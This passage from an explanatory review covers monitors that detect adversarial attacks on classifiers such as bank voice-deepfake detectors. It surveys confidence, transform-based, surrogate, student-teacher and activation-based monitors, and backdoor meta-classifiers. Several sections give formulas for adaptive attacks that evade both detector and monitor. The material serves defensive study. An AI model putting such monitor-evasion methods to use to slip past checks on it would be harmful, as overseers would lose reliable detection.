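# Models that watch a detector for spoofing: designs, failures and evidence

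## What does it mean for one model to watch another for spoofing?

Organisations that deal with people by phone, camera or web form often use a machine-learning model to tell genuine inputs from fake ones. An attacker can sometimes spoof this model by crafting a fake that it labels genuine. One proposed remedy is to run a second model alongside the first to look for signs of manipulation. The first model is called the primary detector, and the second is called the monitor or, in some papers, the meta-model.

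Suppose someone calls a bank, gives a customer's name and asks to move money. The primary detector receives the audio and labels it genuine or synthetic. The monitor receives evidence about the same call and separately scores how likely it is that somebody has manipulated the detector's verdict. Companies already sell primary detectors. Biometric Update's *Zoom expands Pindrop deepfake detection to customer service* reports that Zoom is adding voice authentication and fraud-risk analysis from the firm Pindrop to its contact-centre platform. The sums at stake can be large. Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice* relays a Reuters account of fraudsters who used a lawyer's cloned voice, among other tricks, to get about €95 million out of the Italian private bank Fideuram, though they called its chairman rather than a customer line.

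### Two questions about one call

Whether a voice is fake and whether somebody has attacked the detector are separate questions, and all four combinations can occur.

| | Nobody has altered the audio to mislead the detector | Somebody has altered the audio to mislead the detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine voice** | The customer calls from a noisy street. | The customer calls, and an intruder on the connection adds noise that makes the detector output "synthetic" and locks her out. |
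| **Synthetic voice** | A fraudster feeds a clone from an ordinary text-to-speech program into the call. | The fraudster adds computed noise to the clone so that the detector outputs "genuine". |

The primary detector has to determine whether the voice is fake, and the monitor has to determine whether the audio was altered to fool the detector. The monitor therefore doesn't give a second opinion on whether the voice is fake. If the detector misses an unaltered clone because the speech generator is newer than the detector's training data, the monitor is right to raise no alarm, even though the bank still loses the money.

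The top right cell is easy to overlook, but *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) lists false rejection, along with false acceptance, among the failures that attackers aim for. Because of that cell, the bank cannot simply reverse the detector's label whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Instead, the classifier usually gives no label, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). On a phone line, that would probably mean passing the caller to a human agent.

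### How a fake becomes an attack

A plain fake is synthetic speech that has not been altered to fool the detector. The fraudster can also disguise it physically by playing it through a loudspeaker into the phone, so that the room and the equipment change the sound and may cover the traces left by the speech generator. But replay leaves traces of its own, and Kamel and colleagues mention playback artefacts and room acoustics that do not match. Replay also makes the table's categories a little harder to separate, because a customer on speakerphone in an echoing kitchen may sound much like a deliberate replay, and the waveform does not show whether the effect was intended.

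An adversarial example is a fake altered numerically. Digital audio is a list of numbers, x, and the attacker looks for a second list, δ, such that the detector labels x "synthetic" but x + δ "genuine". The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ. Under the most common norm, no single number may change by more than ε. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sgn(∇J(x))

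Here J is the detector's loss function, which is high when the detector is wrong. The gradient ∇J gives, for each number in the audio, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attacker moves every number by ε in that direction.

One explanation for why changes too small to hear can matter so much treats the detector's score as a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A second of ordinary telephone audio holds 8,000 numbers, so 8,000 tiny shifts add up. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) reports an objection by Tanay and Griffin that w · x also grows with the number of inputs. They instead attribute the effect to decision boundaries that are tilted and lie close to the data.

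An attack's success also depends on how it reaches the detector. Kamel and colleagues distinguish attacks over the line, where the attacker feeds in a digital signal (an internet call, say), from attacks over the air, where a microphone has to pick up the sound. Their survey found that adversarial perturbations work when the attacker has full access to the model but often fail when played through a loudspeaker. Careful attackers can, however, design attacks that work in the physical world. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST, cites printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier.

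Real attackers often don't use mathematical methods. NIST describes a case where researchers went through 4,600 inputs that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation. Most experiments on monitors use computed perturbations, so a monitor's laboratory score may be a poor guide to how well it would handle the tricks used on the bank's line.

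### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute the gradient above exactly. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, for instance by knowing the architecture but not the weights. Definitions vary. NIST counts an attacker who receives confidence scores as black-box, while Kamel and colleagues call that grey-box and reserve "black-box" for attackers who learn only whether the system accepted or rejected them.

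With two models in play, one label is not enough anyway. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) sorts attackers by what they know about the monitor:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a monitor exists and works only against the primary detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the monitoring scheme and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained monitor nor its exact training data.
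- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the monitor's parameters too and can try to evade both models at once.

The middle level of attacker knowledge has the least stable definition. In the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a limited-knowledge attacker knows the monitor's type and the features it uses but not its architecture, and has to estimate the rest.

A "white-box" attack can be a fairly weak test, because the attacker may have every weight of the primary detector without knowing that a monitor exists. An adaptive attack is a much stronger test, since it is designed with knowledge of the monitor and targets both models. Metzen and colleagues argued that access to the monitor is the stronger assumption, because a system often has to show its verdict to users but can keep the monitor's output internal. This is reasonable, but the system's behavior can still reveal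 that output. If a bank transfers every flagged caller to a human agent, an attacker can work out which calls were flagged by calling more than once.

### Where a monitor can find evidence

A monitor's most direct source of evidence is the input. It can take the same waveform as the primary detector and search it for traces of tampering, without using anything from the detector.

The bank can also use the detector's output, which includes a confidence score as well as a label. It can resubmit a slightly noisier or more compressed copy of the call and check how much the score changes. A sharp drop after such a harmless change is suspicious.

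A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns a waveform into a score. Two clips that sound identical can produce different activations, and a monitor can learn which patterns normal calls produce. This requires access to the activations, which a bank has if it runs its own detector. A bank that rents detection as a cloud service usually receives only a label or a score.

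The history of inputs is a different kind of evidence because it shows how a caller behaves over time. A black-box attacker has no access to the detector's gradient and must learn by sending variants and watching the answers. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers consider that few, but several hundred near-identical clips would stand out in a bank's call log. The log does not help against an attacker who builds a substitute model, crafts an adversarial example against it and relies on the example also working against the bank's detector. Such transfer is common enough that NIST treats it as a separate class of attack, and it can leave only one call in the log.

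### How to measure a monitor

Suppose the bank tests its monitor on ten calls, five of which are attacked. The numbers are invented, and a higher score means more suspicion.

- Attacked calls: 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30
- Unattacked calls: 0.75, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10

The bank must pick a threshold score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of attacked calls that score above it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unattacked calls that do. The threshold and its two rates are together called an operating point.

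| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.52 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 60% |

AUROC (AUC in some papers) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random attacked call scores higher than a random unattacked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five attacked and five unattacked calls make 25 pairs. From the highest score to the lowest, the attacked calls score higher than 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2 of the unattacked ones. The attacked call therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

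The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent. At a threshold of 0.52, the monitor lets through one in five attacked calls and flags one in five unattacked calls, so its equal error rate is 20%. In voice research this measure more often describes the primary detector, where a false accept is a synthetic voice that passes as genuine, so readers have to check whether a figure describes the monitor or the primary detector.

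Single-number summaries can leave out what a bank most needs to know. If the unattacked call that scored 0.75 had scored 0.97 instead, and the other scores were unchanged, the equal error rate would stay at 20% and the AUROC would fall only modestly, to 0.72. But the highest detection rate possible without false alarms would fall from 40% to zero, because an unattacked call would now have the highest score.

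This problem is worse when attacks are rare. If 10 calls in 10,000 are attacks, the middle operating point in the table catches 8 of them and raises 1,998 false alarms, about 250 for every attack caught. A monitor that would look respectable in a paper could be useless at that attack rate, and its usefulness depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the AUROC.

### Retraining and backdoor inspection

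Two other defences are easily confused with a monitor. One is to retrain the primary detector so that attacks stop working on it. The main method, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the data with their correct labels. A clone with computed noise is labelled "synthetic" and a customer's voice with computed noise is labelled "genuine", so the detector learns to tell them apart despite the noise. A monitor's training set instead labels both clips "attacked".

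*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) puts detector subnetworks and retraining in separate categories, and Metzen and colleagues called their own method orthogonal to work on making the classifier robust. According to NIST, adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data. By contrast, adding a monitor can leave the detector's weights unchanged, which preserves its accuracy on ordinary calls, but every false alarm from the monitor affects a customer.

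The other related design is the meta-classifier that checks a model for planted backdoors. A backdoored (or Trojaned) model behaves normally until an input contains a secret trigger. For example, a dishonest supplier could sell the bank a detector that labels any audio genuine if it contains a certain faint tone. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a small clean dataset to train many "shadow" models, some benign and some with a wide variety of backdoors. They then ran a set of queries on each model and trained a meta-classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs. The queries were random at first, but were tuned along with the meta-classifier to make the outputs more informative. To inspect a new model, they ran the tuned queries on it. With only 10 queries, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.97 across vision, speech,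 tabular and text tasks. NIST notes that it requires training thousands of shadow models. The more recent *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, has chapters on analysing a model's weights and on trigger inversion, which means reconstructing a backdoor's trigger from the model.

An inspector of this kind judges a model, usually once before deployment, while a monitor judges the inputs on each call. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction between model-level and input-level detection. A bank might well want both, since a detector that passes inspection can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

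### Where the idea came from

By 2013, researchers had shown that tiny computed changes to an input could fool deep neural networks. For the next few years, most defensive work tried to make the networks themselves harder to fool, but around 2017 several groups turned to detecting altered inputs instead. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes early proposals, including a classifier that Li and Li built on the statistics of a network's convolution filters and a small subnetwork that Metzen and colleagues attached to an image classifier in February 2017. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes other groups that trained a separate binary classifier or gave the original network an extra class for adversarial inputs. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018) cites at least five detection papers from 2016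 and 2017. In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed how to bypass ten such methods.

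## What can the input and the detector's answer reveal?

A bank that rents its primary detector can still run a monitor that uses the call's audio and the detector's answer. Every such monitor depends on an assumption about what attacks look like and fails against attacks that violate that assumption.

### Confidence and energy

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes first computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

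p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The monitor that needs the least computation raises an alarm if the largest of these probabilities falls below a threshold. This assumes that the network's probabilities tend to be close together for manipulated inputs.

A related monitor computes an energy score directly from the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Some versions also divide the logits by a constant, which is 1 here. A single high logit makes the energy low. The monitor treats high energy as suspicious because unfamiliar inputs are assumed to produce smaller logits. Energy keeps information that softmax discards. Logits of (4, 0) and (10, 6) both give a largest probability of 0.98, but their energies are −4.02 and −10.02. A bank can compute the energy only if its supplier returns logits.

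The largest probability and the energy cannot distinguish a confident wrong answer from an equally confident correct one, because neither formula depends on which class has the high logit. Suppose a cloned voice gets a logit of 6 for "synthetic" and 1 for "genuine", and the attacker finds noise that swaps the two values. The largest probability is 0.993 and the energy is −6.01 both before and after the attack.

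Common attacks tend to make the detector wrong with high confidence. Gradient attacks raise the detector's loss J, which for a synthetic clip is usually −log p_synthetic. With two classes, p_genuine = 1 − e^(−J), so a loss of 3 gives the genuine label a probability of 0.95, and a loss of 5 gives it 0.993. An attacker who keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped therefore also raises the detector's confidence in the wrong label, without having to plan for it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models* (Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) gives the basic iterative method as an example of an attack that produces wrong answers with high confidence. This method repeats the fast gradient sign step many times with a small step size.

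In a master's thesis from Leiden University, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, Rojas (2025) shows one attacked image from each of four standard datasets, with the classifier's label and confidence.

| Dataset | Original image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | "2", 0.9993 | "5", 0.9702 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | "2", 0.9998 | "9", 1.0 |
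| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | "truck", 0.9746 | "horse", 0.7757 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | "baseball player", 0.6668 | "iPod", 1.0 |

No confidence threshold could catch the attacked ImageNet picture without also flagging the original. But four illustrations are too few to estimate a detection rate, and some attacks do leave the model with low confidence. DeepFool, for example, looks for the nearest decision boundary, where the two leading classes have almost equal probabilities. A confidence monitor has a good chance of catching an input that has only just crossed the boundary, but the attacker can usually evade the monitor by pushing the input a little further.

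### Monitors that read only the input

A monitor that examines the input alone works only if tampering leaves traces that ordinary inputs lack. The monitor can learn those traces from examples, or an engineer can write a test for them.

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, took the first approach in particle physics. They used an attack to estimate how badly undetected flaws in their simulations could mislead a network, although nobody attacks these classifiers in practice. One task was to separate simulated Higgs boson events from background events, with each event described by 30 numbers. The attack changed those numbers until the classifier's label flipped, while keeping the distribution of each number and the correlations between them nearly the same. Physicists routinely check those two properties, so the altered events would pass the usual inspection. The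 fooling ratio, the share of events whose label the attack changes, averaged 0.89 when the attack used the classifier's own gradients.

The monitor was a separate network that learned to tell clean events from attacked ones. Bechtle and colleagues tested it with attacks computed on other classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights. After they removed the attacked events that the monitor caught, the fooling ratio was about 0.05 to 0.08. In similar runs without a monitor the ratio was around 0.7, so the monitor probably caught about nine in ten of the attacks that would have worked. Adversarial training, which retrains the classifier itself, reduced the ratio only to about 0.15 in its best rounds.

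This result is strong, but the test was fairly easy. The monitor had trained on the same kind of attack that it faced in the test, and the attack was not designed to evade it. False alarms were also a problem. In a second task, which involved sprays of particles called jets, the monitor passed only about 80% of clean events at strict thresholds. A bank could not accept that rate, because it would have to send about a fifth of its honest callers to a human agent. The monitor did about as well on real collision data as on simulated events, though it had never trained on real data, which is an encouraging sign that it can generalise.

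Some of those false alarms were also systematic. The team trained the monitor ten times and counted how often each clean event was flagged. If false alarms were random, with probability p in each run, the chance of k false alarms for one event would follow the binomial formula:

P(k) = C(10, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(10−k)

Significantly more events had two, three or four false alarms than this formula predicts. Some clean inputs evidently resemble attacked ones, and retraining the monitor does not fix that. On a phone line, the monitor might flag the same customers repeatedly.

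A toy example from the same study shows why. Each event has only two coordinates. Signal events form a round cluster, background events form a ring around it, and the attack moves background events into the cluster. Many attacked events then sit among real signal events, and the monitor cannot catch them without also flagging the real ones nearby. It caught 56.8% of attacked events and wrongly flagged 21.2% of clean ones. The fooling ratio fell from 0.354 to 0.354 × (1 − 0.568) = 0.153. Real inputs have many more dimensions, so an attack can leave traces in more of them, but the monitor needs enough data to learn those traces. When the physicists cut the training set to 2,500 attacked events and as many clean ones, considerably more attacks got through.

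Chen (2022), in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, wrote a test by hand. Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to a particular customer, which is a different job from spotting synthetic speech. The attack, called FAKEBOB, adds small changes to an impostor's recording until the system accepts it, and needs only the system's scores to do so. Chen observed that these changes behave like white noise, which spreads evenly over time and frequency. Natural speech has pauses, and a pause usually contains very little energy at high frequencies. The test measures how quiet the quietest moment is:

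1. Cut the audio into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds.
2. Split each window into its frequencies with a Fourier transform, and add up the energy between 7 and 8 kHz.
3. Take the lowest total over all windows as the score.

In symbols, with S[k, m] for the Fourier value at frequency k in window m, and f for the lowest frequency that counts:

Q = min_m Σ_{k≥f} |S[k, m]|²

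In one clip, the attack raised Q about 250-fold, from 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ to at least 1.9 × 10⁻³. Chen set the threshold at 1.52 × 10⁻⁴, the mean score of 480 trusted clips plus three standard deviations. The test raised no false alarms on 120 other clips and missed 1 of 1,872 attacked clips. However, the data came from nine speakers in a collection of audiobook recordings, and the highest-scoring clean clip reached 1.51 × 10⁻⁴, just below the threshold, so slightly noisier recordings would have caused false alarms.

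Chen's analysis also predicts when the test will fail. During a silent pause, a window contains only the attacker's noise, whose variance is σ². The expected energy in the band is then about (3/8)(W − 1)Mσ², or roughly 4,940σ², where W = 400 is the number of samples in a window and M = 33 is the number of frequencies in the band. Of the several hundred windows in a five-second clip, the one with the least energy has about 2,057σ². Setting this equal to the threshold gives σ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, and noise weaker than that should usually go undetected.

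When Chen halved the smallest perturbation budget, σ dropped to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ and the test missed 93% of attacked clips. But the weaker attack fooled the verification system only 42% of the time, compared with 90% at the attack's usual budget. Chen also found that an attacker who knows the test can evade it by leaving enough of the quietest moments untouched.

Moving the test to a bank's phone line would take more work. Ordinary telephone audio has 8,000 samples per second and cannot carry frequencies above 4 kHz, so the band Chen used is missing. The bank would need a lower band, where speech has more energy. Steady traffic noise could also fill the pauses and make an honest caller look like an attacker.

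### Transform and compare

Resubmitting an altered copy of the input relies on the assumption that an ordinary answer depends on broad features, which survive mild compression or smoothing, and that an adversarial perturbation is finely tuned and easily damaged.

Feature squeezing, which dates from 2017, applies this idea to images. It reduces the number of colour levels or smooths neighbouring pixels, because classifiers accept far more detail than they need and attackers can exploit the excess. A common way to compare the two answers is the L1 distance, which adds up the changes in all class probabilities:

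d(x) = Σ_i |p_i(x) − p_i(t(x))|

Here t(x) is the altered copy. The distance is 0 if the answer does not change and 2 if all the probability moves from one class to another.

Suppose the bank's detector assigns a call a probability of 0.97 for "genuine" and 0.03 for "synthetic". The monitor compresses the audio slightly and resubmits it, and the probabilities change to 0.35 and 0.65. The distance between the two answers is |0.97 − 0.35| + |0.03 − 0.65| = 0.62 + 0.62 = 1.24. If the bank's threshold is 0.50, the monitor raises an alarm.

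The alarm can go off even if the label stays the same. A change from (0.97, 0.03) to (0.70, 0.30) gives a distance of 0.54, which also triggers the alarm, although both answers are "genuine". A borderline call that moves from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.40, 0.60) changes its label, but the distance is only 0.30, so the call passes. The bank would choose the threshold by running the same test on ordinary calls and finding the distance that, say, only 5% of them exceed.

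Feldsar and colleagues tested feature squeezing at roughly that false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, it detected 96% of successful attacks by the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for a very small perturbation, and 94% of those by DeepFool. It detected no attacks by the basic iterative method or the closely related projected gradient descent.

The size of the attacks probably explains much of this. The iterative attacks could change each pixel by 10% to 30% of its range. In Rojas's experiments, a budget of about 3% reduced a different classifier's accuracy on the same dataset to 0.35%. The larger budget may have pushed the images so far into the wrong class that squeezing could not return them to the correct one. The answer would then be wrong but stable, so the distance would be close to zero.

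The zeros may also be partly due to the set-up. Feldsar and colleagues could not reproduce the original CIFAR-10 results for feature squeezing, which included an average detection rate of 83.6% on gradient-based attacks like these. They suspected the cause was how they generated the attacks, because their network ended in logits while the original network ended in softmax probabilities.

MagNet replaces the fixed transformation with a learned one. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an input, on clean data only. The rebuilt copy should look like a clean input, so a large difference between the detector's answers to the original and the copy is suspicious. MagNet did better than feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, with an average detection rate of 79%, but its performance depended heavily on the attacks used to choose its settings. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing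 images, it caught every basic-iterative attack when its settings were chosen using that attack, but none when they were chosen using DeepFool.

Each transformation requires another run of the detector. This adds delay to a live call, and a bank that pays per query would pay at least twice for every caller.

### Simple models as a second opinion

The bank can also give the unchanged input to another model. Feldsar and colleagues trained simple models, called surrogates, to predict the answers of a convolutional neural network, a type of network common in image recognition. The surrogates included decision trees, support vector machines and a nearest-neighbour method, which labels an image according to the most similar training examples. The researchers expected an attack computed for the neural network to affect the surrogates differently or not at all.

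The team tried three scores:

- **Different label:** the monitor raises an alarm if the surrogate and the network choose different classes.
- **Distance:** it computes the L1 distance between the two sets of probabilities and compares it with a threshold.
- **Low confidence:** it raises an alarm if the surrogate's largest probability is too low. This avoids the weakness of ordinary confidence monitors as long as the attack makes only the network confident.

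Several surrogates then voted on each image. The table gives the detection rate for attacks that had fooled the network, followed by the false-alarm rate. The tests used 23 attack settings on each dataset.

| Monitor | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, different label | 91% / 2.5% | 89% / 6.5% | 76% / 4.1% |
| Surrogates, distance | 92% / 4.8% | 98% / 5.6% | 88% / 5.9% |
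| Surrogates, low confidence | 89% / 4.9% | 98% / 5.5% | 82% / 7.3% |
| Feature squeezing | 97% / 3.0% | 62% / 4.5% | 39% / 3.0% |
| MagNet | 100% / 5.3% | 92% / 7.3% | 79% / 7.3% |

The surrogates never failed completely, as feature squeezing sometimes did. On CIFAR-10, the distance score caught every attack by the iterative methods but only about 68% of those by DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which feature squeezing detected well. Because the two methods had different weaknesses, a bank might gain something from running both.

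But surrogates sometimes need access to the network's internals. On MNIST, the best label-based monitor used only the raw images. On CIFAR-10, surrogates trained on raw images were too inaccurate, so the team gave them the network's activations instead. An inaccurate surrogate causes false alarms. If it disagrees with the network on 10% of ordinary inputs, a monitor that flags every disagreement has a 10% false-alarm rate. Detecting synthetic speech is probably closer in difficulty to CIFAR-10 than to MNIST, so a bank that sees only labels or scores may struggle to build an accurate enough surrogate.

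Feldsar and colleagues also tested an attacker who had the neural network and knew which surrogates the defender used and how they were trained, but not their final parameters. The attacker trained replacements on a similar dataset and tried to fool both the network and the replacements. On MNIST, the detection rate fell to 17% for the distance score but was still 74% for the label score and 89% for the confidence score. Fooling the network alone took an average of 51 queries, while attacks that also targeted the confidence score took about 10,000.

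The distance score did badly because its thresholds were loose, averaging 0.85 on MNIST. Two models that output (0.70, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.70) predict different labels, but their distance is only 0.80, so the monitor raises no alarm. When the team applied the label check to the images designed to beat the distance score, it caught 80% of them. The team did not run the harder test of an attacker with the surrogates' exact parameters.

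### Students that imitate a teacher

Rojas used disagreement in another way, borrowing a method that factories use to find defective products. A large network, the teacher, describes each part of an image as a list of numbers. Ten smaller networks, the students, learn to reproduce those numbers using only clean images, so they should copy the teacher well on clean images and badly on manipulated ones.

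The monitor measures two things. The error e is the average squared distance between the students' outputs and the teacher's. The variance v measures how much the students differ from one another. Each is put on a common scale using its mean μ and standard deviation s on clean images, and the two are then added:

score = (e − μ_e)/s_e + (v − μ_v)/s_v

An image whose error is three standard deviations above normal and whose variance is two above normal gets a score of 5.

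This design needs access to the detector's internals because the teacher uses the same weights as the classifier it protects. Rojas chose to share the weights because an attack that changes the classifier's label should also disturb the teacher's output in ways the students have never learned to match.

The thesis tested the monitor against two attackers. The first had the classifier's weights but did not know about the monitor. The second had both models' weights and tried to fool the classifier while keeping the monitor's score low. The table's middle columns describe the first attacker, who could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. The partial AUROC counts only false-alarm rates up to 20%, so a perfect monitor scores 0.20 and guessing scores 0.02. The last column gives the second attacker's success against both models, with the monitor's false-alarm rate set to 10%.

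| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy under attack | Monitor's partial AUROC | Success against both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 0.200 | None |
| SVHN | 3% | 0.185 | About 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.35% | 0.087 | Very high |
| ImageNet | 0% | 0.023 | Very high |

The monitor worked well where attacks need large changes to succeed. On MNIST, it could detect a 3% change even though that change hardly affected the classifier. On ImageNet, a 3% change fooled the classifier every time and the monitor was barely better than guessing, even though the attacker was not trying to evade the monitor.

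The new monitor stood out only on SVHN, where the attack beat the three rival monitors almost every time. Rojas writes in the abstract that it was the only monitor to remain robust on two of the four datasets, but on MNIST the attack also failed against the three rivals.

Even the SVHN result may understate what an attacker could achieve. The attack took only 20 steps for each of 12 settings, which balanced the two goals differently. Trying all 12 on one image took about 100 seconds on a single graphics card, and Rojas considered a longer search impractical. A fraudster who hopes to steal a large sum could easily search for longer, so 20% is best read as a lower bound. The attack could also change pixels by only 10% of their range, while Feldsar and colleagues allowed up to 30% on MNIST, so a looser limit might also have produced some successes.

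### Why two models can make the same mistake

A second model is a useful check only if it does not fail on the same inputs as the first. In the physics study, the attack on Higgs events had a fooling ratio of 0.89 against the classifier it was computed on. The ratio still averaged about 0.7 across classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. If a bank used one such model to check another, most successful attacks would make both give the same wrong answer, and the monitor would detect nothing unusual.

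The shared training data is one likely reason. Models learn whatever patterns help them separate the classes in that data, including faint ones that an attacker can imitate. If the training set contains no examples from a new speech generator, both models may also give the same wrong answer to its clones. Surrogates and students carry a further risk because they are trained to copy the first model. A perfect copy would always give the same answer as the first model, even when that answer is wrong.

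Using a different kind of model can reduce the overlap. Rojas warned that students with the same architecture as their teacher might learn to imitate it even on unusual inputs, and so used much smaller networks that see only a patch of the image at a time. Feldsar and colleagues found some indirect support for this. On MNIST, their surrogates caught 98% to 99% of successful attacks on a deep network but only 89% to 92% on a simpler one. They suggested that the simpler network might have been too similar to the surrogates, but did not test this separately.

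But a model that differs too much from the detector will also disagree with it on ordinary inputs, as the raw-image surrogates did on CIFAR-10. The bank needs a second model that usually agrees with the detector on ordinary calls and usually disagrees with it on attacked ones. The second model's accuracy on ordinary calls shows only whether it meets the first requirement. To check the second, the bank has to attack the detector and count how often both models fail on the same call.

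## What can the detector's internal activity reveal?

A bank that runs its own primary detector can record the detector's intermediate values and give them to the monitor along with the audio and the verdict. An attacker usually pushes the final score towards "genuine" without constraining the intermediate values, so those values may be unusual even when the score looks normal.

### Why attacks leave traces inside a network

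A neural network processes an input in layers, each made up of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, then adds the products and a constant. In most modern networks, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron with an activation of zero is called inactive. The last layer combines the activations it receives into a score.

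Many sets of activations lead to the same score. Suppose the last layer of the bank's detector receives three activations, a, b and c, and computes the score for "genuine" as a + b − c.

| Call | Activations (a, b, c) | Score for "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine customer | (4, 3, 1) | 6 |
| First attacked clone | (9, 0, 3) | 6 |
| Second attacked clone | (9, 8, 11) | 6 |

A monitor that reads only the score cannot separate these calls. But if genuine calls always activate the first two neurons together and rarely produce a value above 5, a monitor that also reads the neurons can distinguish both clones from genuine calls. The first clone activates an unusual combination of neurons, while the second activates the usual combination with unusual values.

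*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found both patterns in real attacks on image classifiers. Attacks that make large changes to a few pixels tend to alter which neurons become active from one layer to the next. Attacks that make tiny changes to many pixels tend to shift the values in the first few layers, where most neurons are active for every input.

A monitor can learn such traces only if they are regular. Metzen and colleagues built on Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted decision boundaries. On that view, an attacked input sits slightly outside the region of ordinary data, toward a nearby boundary, and a small network can learn these directions if they are consistent across attacks. Random selection among many equally good perturbations would make an attack much harder to learn. Metzen and colleagues took their own success as evidence that the attacks they tried were consistent, and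 suggested that future attackers might add randomness on purpose.

### Training a network on the activations

The monitor that Metzen and colleagues built is a small subnetwork that branches off the classifier at one of its layers. They trained it in three steps:

1. Train the classifier on clean images as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run an attack on every training image, which doubles the size of the dataset.
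3. Label the originals 0 and the attacked copies 1, and train the subnetwork to output the probability that an image is an attacked one.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly. The attacks could change each colour value by 1 to 4 levels out of 255, or by a comparable amount under another norm, which people could not see. The subnetwork correctly classified more than 80% of images as attacked or clean for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% for every attack that pushed it below 10%. Half the images in each test set were attacked, so these figures mix the detection rate with the false-alarm rate.

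The best place for the branch depended on the attack. A middle layer worked best against the fast gradient sign method and its iterative versions, while DeepFool was easier to detect from a later layer. A bank that does not know which attack to expect would have to compromise on one layer or attach several branches.

The team repeated the test on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, using a different classifier. Accuracy was at least 85% except against the weakest version of one iterative attack, where the subnetwork did no better than guessing. Yet a subnetwork trained on a version of the same attack with three times the budget recognised the weak version 78% of the time. The weak version evidently left traces that the first subnetwork had not learned to detect. A 50% score in a test therefore does not prove that an attack is undetectable.

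Subnetworks also detected some attacks they had not trained on better than others. On CIFAR-10, those trained on small perturbations detected large ones reasonably well, but the reverse did not hold. Training on the iterative attack helped detect the simpler one-step attack, but training on the one-step attack did not work well against the iterative one. A bank would do better to train its monitor on the strongest and subtlest attacks it can produce.

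Metzen and colleagues then tried an attacker who had the weights of both networks. Each step of this attack combines two gradients:

step = α · [(1 − σ) · sgn(∇J_classifier) + σ · sgn(∇J_monitor)]

J_classifier is the classifier's loss, J_monitor is high when the monitor labels the image clean, and α is the step size. σ sets the balance between fooling the classifier and fooling the monitor. At σ = 0.3, a pixel moves a full step if the two gradients point the same way. If they point opposite ways, it moves 40% of a step in the direction that fools the classifier.

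At σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, the subnetwork's accuracy fell almost to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. The attacker needed to change each colour value by only one level out of 255. The team then retrained the subnetwork, generating new joint attacks with random values of σ throughout training. Its accuracy rose above 70% for every σ, although the test attacks were generated the same way as the training attacks.

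Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, moved the monitor out of the classifier and into a separate network. This network reads the activations of the classifier's dense layers, in which every neuron receives numbers from every neuron in the layer before. The idea came from software testing for neural networks, where engineers record which neurons a set of test inputs activates. For each input, they joined the activations into one list and trained the monitor to label it clean or attacked. They trained a separate monitor for each of several attacks, and another on all of them together.

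The error rates differed greatly between the two image datasets:

| Dataset | Mean false-alarm rate | Mean share of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22% | 16% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are close to the middle operating point in the invented bank example, so if attacks were rare, false alarms would far outnumber them here too.

For individual attacks, Sperl and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate R with the share P of alarms that are correct:

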